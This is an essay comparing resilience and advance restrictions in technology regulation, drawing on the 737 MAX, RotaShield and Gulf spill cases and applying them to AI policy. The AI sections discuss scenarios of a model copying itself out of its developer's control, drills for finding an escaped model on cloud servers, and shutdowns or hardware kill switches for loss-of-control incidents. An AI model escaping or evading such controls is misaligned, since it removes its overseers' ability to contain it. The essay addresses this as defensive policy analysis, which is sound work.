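The FAA could have grounded the MAX. In 2013 it had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, after two battery failures that killed nobody. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that without a software fix, the MAX could have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, assuming that 99 crews in 100 would cope with the fault. The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the fix.

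On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, and 157 people died. China grounded the plane on March 11, European regulators on March 12, and the FAA on March 13. The MAX did not fly passengers in the United States again until late 2020.

Grounding stopped the harm completely, so regulators had the capacity from the start. If the FAA had grounded the aircraft in December, and Ethiopia had followed, those 157 people would probably have lived. But the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. Fifteen crashes over several decades is about one every three years, and the risk in any one month was much lower while the fleet was small. Regulators do not normally ground an airliner after a single accident.

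The FAA had monitoring, an estimate of the risk and the power to act, so the MAX had both kinds of measure. But nobody had agreed in advance what estimate would lead to a grounding. BP and the government had made such an agreement for their pressure test. A similar rule for aircraft might have required the FAA either to ground the plane or to publish its reasons for not doing so. Airlines and pilots could then have questioned the assumption about crews roughly three months before the second crash.

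### RotaShield: a quick withdrawal and its cost elsewhere

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in small children. The FDA approved RotaShield, the first vaccine against it, in August 1998. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed a bowel obstruction called intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 unvaccinated infants. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but the manufacturer listed the condition on the label, and the government's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring after approval.

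By early July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports. An early comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated infants in California also pointed to a risk, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. On July 16 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. The manufacturer withdrew it in October. Later studies put the risk at about one in 10,000 infants.

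This is close to the combination Marchant and Stevens recommend. The monitoring worked partly because officials knew from the trials what to look for, and they cannot count on having that knowledge with an unfamiliar technology. Doctors did not need any equipment to stop giving the vaccine. Families could claim from a federal fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, without proving that anyone was at fault, but the fund did not prevent any injuries.

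Rotavirus killed a few dozen children a year in the United States, where a safer vaccine seemed worth waiting for. It killed roughly 440,000 a year elsewhere, nearly all in poorer countries. The ethicist Charles Weijer argued in the BMJ in 2000 that the vaccine's benefits there might outweigh its risk. If a million infants in those countries had received the vaccine when about one in 300 children died of rotavirus, and it had halved that risk, it would have prevented about 1,700 deaths and caused about 100 bowel obstructions. Even if every obstruction had been fatal, the vaccine would have saved about 17 times as many children as it killed.

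The next rotavirus vaccines reached their first markets in 2004 and 2006, and the World Health Organization did not recommend them for every country until 2009. They carry a small risk of the same obstruction, and health authorities now accept that risk. It is uncertain how many lives RotaShield would have saved in the meantime, because it was expensive and poorer countries had no ready way to pay for it. But if it had reached one child in twenty in those countries and halved their risk of dying from rotavirus, it would have prevented about 11,000 deaths a year.

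The CDC did its job of protecting American children, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether the vaccine should stay available elsewhere. Although the suspension was formally reversible, health ministers in other countries would have struggled to defend giving children a vaccine that the United States had rejected. A second review, by a body that considered those children, might have kept the vaccine in use where it was most valuable.

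### Which combinations the cases support

How much capacity a regulator needs seems to depend on whether the harm ends when people stop using the technology. It ended when airlines stopped flying the MAX, and it ended soon after RotaShield vaccinations stopped, because most of the obstructions came within two weeks of a dose. In cases like these, monitoring and a power to suspend can be most of what the regulator needs. But a leaking oil well keeps leaking after an order to stop work, and an engineered microbe or a stolen AI model could also keep doing harm. For these technologies, a quick decision achieves little unless somebody has the equipment to carry it out.

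The Gulf spill is good evidence for combining response plans with equipment that engineers have already built and tested. The MAX is good evidence for combining a power to suspend with a rule about when to use it. RotaShield supports combining monitoring with a power to suspend and a later review of the suspension.

The evidence here gives much less support to combining quick detection with money. BP could pay for the whole improvised effort, and a smaller company might have taken longer, but money could not make up for the months in which nobody had built a capping stack. The Texas and Michigan studies suggest that bonds and insurance reduce harm mostly by changing how firms behave before an accident.

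None of the three cases shows that combining the two kinds of measure achieves more than the sum of their separate effects. Showing this would require a comparison in which the technology stayed the same and only one measure changed. The cases are also famous, and a regulator that quietly contained a fault with one kind of measure would be unlikely to appear among them.

### Cost, responsibility and duplication

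An obvious objection to combining the two kinds of measure is that a legislature has to pay for both. Marchant and Stevens accept that monitoring is expensive and that too many backups can make a technology unaffordable. After the spill, four large oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared containment system, and BP's bill eventually passed $60 billion. If ready equipment could halve such a loss, it would be worth $1 billion as long as the chance of another blowout on that scale during the equipment's lifetime was above about one in 30. This estimate ignores running costs, and nobody knows the true chance.

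Sharing equipment lowers the cost for each company. GAO describes two non-profit organisations that drilling companies set up to keep capping stacks and other equipment ready. These organisations also give small companies access to equipment that only a company like BP could have paid for alone.

Dividing the work among several bodies can also leave nobody responsible. In Houston the drilling regulator worked on the third floor of BP's offices and a team from the national laboratories on the eighteenth. One of the regulator's employees, who was there for more than two months, told the commission's staff that he never dealt with the laboratory team. BP answered the government's questions but did not volunteer data. The admiral in charge did not tell BP that it needed his personal approval for major steps until July 8, 79 days after the explosion.

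Overlap helped with the MAX because other countries' regulators acted while the FAA was still waiting. The difference may be that each regulator could ground the plane in its own airspace without anyone's agreement, whereas the teams in Houston were all working on one well. Several regulators are useful when each can act alone, but when they have to act together, one person should have the final say, and everyone should know who before an accident happens.

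The objection about duplication is right in some cases. The MAX had two of the sensors that misled its software, but the software used only one at a time. Comparing them would probably have prevented both crashes, and a quicker grounding would then have added little. Measures that look like duplicates may also fail to back each other up. The blowout preventer had five closing devices called rams, but only one could cut the drill pipe and seal the well. A legislature should therefore ask what each measure would do if the others failed, and drop those that would add nothing.

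### Response planning for AI

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that planning for AI accidents has been similarly lopsided. The leading developers' policies concentrate on prevention, with tests, conditions for release and limits on use. They also contain clear triggers and name who decides, but the triggers are internal to each company and deal with one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha finds little in them about how developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments would respond together if prevention failed. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but fail to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how serious the situation is.

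This argument is based on reading the policies, not on a systematic count. California's SB 53 does address response, since it requires large developers to explain how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents. But it does not require them to plan with anyone else, and in June 2026 Anthropic and the government worked out their terms during the crisis.

Mengesha explains that a company pays the whole cost of standby capacity while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also like to keep their plans vague, because a published trigger limits what they can do later.

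The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would write scenarios, and each organisation would file a plan stating what would trigger it to act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and for plans that duplicate or obstruct each other. Companies could also post bonds they would lose if they failed to act on their own triggers.

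Part of the case for the registry comes from laboratory games about climate change, in which players had to contribute enough money together to avoid a catastrophe. When they did not know how much they needed, cooperation collapsed. A registry would show each company what the others intended to do, but not how dangerous the next model was, so it would remove only part of that uncertainty.

Mengesha acknowledges a more practical risk, that organisations will file detailed plans they cannot carry out. BP filed such a plan. After the spill, the Department of the Interior began using unannounced drills to test whether companies could contain a blowout, but by early 2012 it had held only two and had set no timetable for more.

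An AI registry would need drills from the start. To rehearse for an escaped model, the authority could hide a harmless test program on rented servers, ask the cloud companies to find it and shut it down, and time how long they took. A company that had written a plan but never practiced it would probably do badly.

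## Whether resilience can replace restrictions in advance

If the drills showed that cloud companies could find and shut down an escaped model within an hour, a legislature might ask whether it still needed to require tests and licences before release. Marchant and Stevens think a sound resilience system does justify less precaution. Others made this argument before them, and it depends heavily on the system being sound.

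### The case for trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people find out what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He and Adam Wildavsky gave the reasoning in an encyclopedia article for Econlib. To prevent a harm, officials must know what will go wrong, how likely it is and how to stop it without making things worse, and they often can't know all this. Recovery depends on general resources such as knowledge, wealth and energy, which a society can use on problems nobody foresaw. Economic growth supplies those resources, so a restriction that slows growth can leave people less safe.

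The article cites an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every hazard from the workplace. Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* in the Cato Journal accepted that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that extra wealth always helps, noting that Utah was poorer than Nevada, yet its people lived much longer. Katzman suggested prevention for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and a general capacity to respond for unfamiliar ones. This does not address the hard case of a technology that is both unfamiliar and possibly catastrophic.

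Adam Thierer, who writes on technology policy, turned a similar view into a legal default called permissionless innovation. Anyone may try a new technology unless somebody makes a compelling case that it will cause serious harm, whereas precaution puts the burden of proof on the innovator. His *Permissionless Innovation* warns that a precautionary default leads to fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) applies the argument to AI and treats the choice of default as crucial, even though most real rules fall between precaution and permissionless innovation.

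Marchant and Stevens present resilience as the backstop that makes this default safer. They compare this approach to software companies releasing an early version that they know has bugs and asking users to report them. They thought AI suited this approach because the danger of a superintelligence was "diffuse and distant".

None of these writers rejects precaution altogether. Marchant and Stevens reserve it for harm that is likely to be serious and irreversible. According to Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer would accept it where regulators can show that the consequences could be "irreversible, immediate, and catastrophic". Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The disagreement is therefore about which technologies warrant precaution and who has to prove that they do.

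An invented example shows why the exception is necessary. A product has a 5 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000, and a restriction that would prevent the harm would also deprive society of benefits worth 20. Without a response, the expected harm from release is 50, so the restriction is worthwhile. If a response could stop 75 percent of the harm, the expected harm would fall to 12.5, and the restriction would no longer be worthwhile. The two options break even when the response stops 60 percent of the harm. If the possible harm were 100,000, the response would have to stop 99.6 percent to break even. Good resilience can replace restrictions that prevent moderate harms, but for the largest harms it would have to be nearly perfect.

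### An AI policy built on resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) propose an AI policy centred on resilience. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations were slow to adapt. They also think people can keep control of AI without drastic intervention.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation above, at least for AI, because nobody has a sound basis for a figure like 5 percent. They therefore look for policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong.

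They agree with Marchant and Stevens that restrictions in advance suit AI poorly, because nobody can establish its risks before people use it. They also broaden resilience to include making harm less likely after a shock, such as the theft of a model's weights, as well as limiting harm that has already begun. They sort resilience measures into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Effect if AI becomes superintelligent |
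|---|---|---|
| Strengthening society in general | A free press, fair labour markets | Still helps |
| Groundwork for defence | Research on risks, transparency duties, expertise in government | Still helps |
| Specific safeguards | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Still helps |
| Spreading AI and its oversight | Open-weight models, several competing regulators | Could make AI harder to control |

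They call everything in the first three rows "no regret" policies and recommend pursuing the fourth group cautiously for now, while staying ready to change course. Changing course is possible with competing regulators, because a legislature can merge them again, but not with open-weight models, because nobody can take back the copies. Publishing the weights therefore gives up an option, in Arrow and Fisher's terms.

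Narayanan and Kapoor defend open models by criticizing what they call nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few companies or countries. They argue that the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper. Relying on a few companies' models, they say, would invite common-cause failures of the kind that let worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, and would leave society badly prepared if a model leaked.

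### Thompson's call for extraordinary measures

Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, took up their question of whether AI is normal. He accepted much of their economic argument, since American unemployment was still low, but he thought the risks were different. Developers do not know what a new model will be able to do, and he thought this could justify "extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling dangerous products.

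Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) replied in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They complained that Thompson had left "extraordinary" undefined, and proposed three signs of such a measure:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
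- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these signs a measure shows, the stronger the justification it needs. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 showed all three.

Their main objection is that such measures would cause only a short delay. Nuclear controls work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that the best models are a few months ahead of those available to anyone. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to restrict open-weight models, and perhaps the movement of researchers too. They add that American governments have overreached before. In the 1990s officials restricted the export of encryption software and wanted a way into private communications. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption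 now protects online banking.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spend effort on defence than on restrictions in advance. Automated programs have been better than people at finding software flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was rough, with teenagers knocking major shopping sites offline. They also admit that restricting the most advanced models may help for a short time.

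They also concede that resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they describe the US government's record on all this as underwhelming. An order to a few companies needs only the president. This concession seems to me more damaging than they allow. They conclude that the government should get better at ordinary policymaking. But if a government relaxes the rules and then fails to build the defences, the public has neither, and Marchant and Stevens justified lighter rules only where resilience measures are in place.

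### Harm that is permanent or too fast

A 2026 critique, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that a risk of vast harm should not be ignored just because its probability is small. Its most concrete example is an engineered pathogen, which a person could create more easily with help from an AI model, even if no AI went rogue. Recalls and compensation funds could not undo the resulting deaths.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack depends on steps that AI cannot do for the attacker, such as obtaining materials and working with equipment. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, which would also stop attackers who don't use AI. A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), gives some support to the claim about AI's limits. In a real laboratory, help from AI made no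 significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might gain more from them than a novice.

Screening DNA orders is itself a restriction in advance, because the supplier has to check the customer before anything goes wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan have kept precaution but moved it from the AI developer to the laboratory supplier, where it may well work better. The critique accepts that their policy conclusions about resilience can hold even if AI is not a normal technology. On biology, the two sides mostly disagree about whether to restrict the AI models as well.

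Speed is a separate problem, because in the earlier model of speed and capacity, a response that starts after all the harm has occurred prevents none of it. Automatic responses are the best solution. After the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new automatic halts to trading. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends similar "circuit breakers" for AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise. Somebody still has to choose the trigger beforehand, which is easy for a falling share price but much harder for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

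### Is the danger still distant?

The judgement that AI's gravest risks were distant dates from 2017, before ChatGPT, and has held up poorly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. Earlier, even the group's forecaster who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. These are forecasts by people who have long expected rapid progress, but METR's measurements at Anthropic, described earlier, point the same way.

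Recent evidence also weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's own predictions. They wrote in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, from the forecasting site Metaculus, reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. The professionals' lead had fallen from about 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. The tie does not refute the prediction, but further gains by the bots could.

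Kapoor and Narayanan's best reply is that better models do not change society until people use them. A Gallup survey, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), found that 16 percent of American employees used AI at work every day, a small share for such a capable technology. This reply supports their forecast about jobs much better than their advice about misuse because, as they acknowledge, an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adapt. By Marchant and Stevens's reasoning, a risk that has become both near and irreversible calls for more precaution, whatever they concluded about AI in 2017.

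### Who takes the risk and who bears it

Resilience measures may encourage the risks they are meant to contain. Marchant and Stevens rely on a version of this effect, since they want resilience measures to let society go ahead with technologies it might otherwise hold back. But developers and regulators may relax more than the measures justify, as Japan's nuclear regulators seem to have done when they trusted backup generators.

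Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies, but this makes the moral hazard worse. If taxpayers pay to protect hospitals against AI-assisted hacking, the developer of the hacking tool has less reason to be careful. A defender of resilience could answer that hospitals need protection from ordinary criminals anyway, and that a government licence can also make a company complacent. The stronger answer is to charge companies for the risk they create, as bonding companies did in Texas when they asked more from the worst oil producers. Kapoor and Narayanan's four groups of resilience measures include nothing of that kind.

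Critics in political theory go further and object to the idea of resilience itself. Finkenbusch (2022) reviews their arguments in *Resilience as the Policing of Critique*. Jonathan Joseph, for example, sees resilience as a way for the state to hand responsibility for crises to individuals and communities, who must adapt because nobody will protect them. Others cited in the review reply that resilience need not work this way, and that researchers should check case by case. The political scientist Daniel Aldrich welcomes local responsibility, because close-knit communities often recover well with little outside help.

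There are signs that responsibility for AI's harms is shifting to its users. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* gives the example of ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, which leaves the checking to the user. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want people at the lowest possible level to control AI, which would give a school or a small clinic more freedom but also more to defend. They want governments to pay for some of that defense, including security tests for hospitals and schools. An essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center argues that institutions must be resilient because individuals cannot spot every error on their own, and that people should be able to challenge an automated decision and have it changed.

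Procedural measures such as monitoring and periodic review may prevent the next injury, but they do not compensate people who have already been hurt, as substantive measures such as bonds and compensation funds do. Katzman made a similar point against Wildavsky, who disliked the American system of injury lawsuits. People are least willing to accept a technology that benefits many and ruins a few, so sharing those losses could make them more willing to take the risks that Wildavsky wanted them to take.

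### Software flaws in 2026

Resilience should work best in software security, because defenders can examine their own code and a company can copy a repair to every user at almost no cost. In 2026, AI found flaws much faster than before, which tested this expectation on a large scale.

By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Attackers were exploiting about 1.4 percent of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

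If that steady share applies to all recorded flaws, about 1,400 would be exploited in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 in 2025. But most of these flaws were already in the software, and once a defender reports one, attackers can no longer use it against people who install the repair.

Repairs have been uneven. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Few organisations have Microsoft's staff. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected organisations early access to the company's strongest hacking models so that they can secure their software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports VulnCheck's count from Anthropic's public ledger, which listed 217 flaws as fixed and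 another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 percent were listed as fixed, although some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger does not show.

In the earlier model's terms, AI has made detection much faster but has not improved capacity as much. The programme would probably prevent more harm now by paying maintainers than by finding another thousand flaws.

The emergency over PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, went better. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit the language and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency patches on October 21, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites could install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026)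 reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

Supporters of resilience can fairly claim that defenders used widely available models to find the flaws first, and that a public warning and a quick repair seem to have prevented a disaster. A rule keeping those models from the public might also have kept them from the researchers. Open-weight models are also following closely, as Kapoor and Narayanan expected. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still scored 81 percent on a hacking test, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor (The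 Next Web, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

Supporters of restrictions can point out that Glasswing began with one, since Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April and released a model of the same class, with safeguards, only in June. The delay gave defenders a head start of about two months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release can help by giving defenders this kind of head start. And the PHP case is a single emergency with five days of evidence, in which secrecy failed and large organisations had to restrict their own services.

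The year's events support short restrictions that give defenders time to prepare, as long as defenders use that time, but they give much less support to permanent ones. They also don't settle what to do about a pathogen, because nobody can protect every person against it overnight.

### When the response does damage

The websites that limited access during the PHP emergency protected themselves but became less available to users. Hurried repairs can also do harm. In November the US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the National Security Agency to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

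Gruetzemacher applies this point to far worse emergencies, in which AI systems escape human control. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, defines these as cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher sorts responses by the damage they would do. A company might contain a minor incident within one data centre. A serious one could require officials to shut down cloud regions or parts of the internet. The worst could require them to cut electricity, which might interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

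He argues that officials should use a response only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the response would do. The probability of the incident matters too. Suppose an incident would cause harm of 1,000, and shutting down networks would prevent 80 percent of it but do damage of 200. Officials should act once they think the incident is more than 25 percent likely. If stored food and backup power cut the damage from the shutdown to 80, that threshold falls to 10 percent. In this case, resilience makes a drastic restriction easier to use, because officials could intervene earlier and on weaker evidence.

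If people could not regain control after losing it, recovery would be impossible, so Gruetzemacher proposes building limits into machines beforehand. Robots would stop working without regular authorisation from equipment that people control, and every large power system would have a physical shutdown that no hacker could override. He calls this resilience, but a law requiring it would be a restriction in advance on anyone who makes robots or runs a power station. In the worst cases, then, resilience and restrictions in advance involve much the same measures.

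The *International AI Safety Report* also treats resilience as an addition to safeguards on AI models. It discusses stronger infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats, on the grounds that those safeguards will fail to prevent some incidents.

Gruetzemacher thinks resilience is politically easier than slowing AI down, though he expects regulating technologies with both peaceful and dangerous uses to be harder. So far, however, he writes that no state has acted on research into how to feed people after a catastrophic loss of infrastructure. Until a state does, its leaders will have good reason to hesitate before ordering the shutdown his plan may require.
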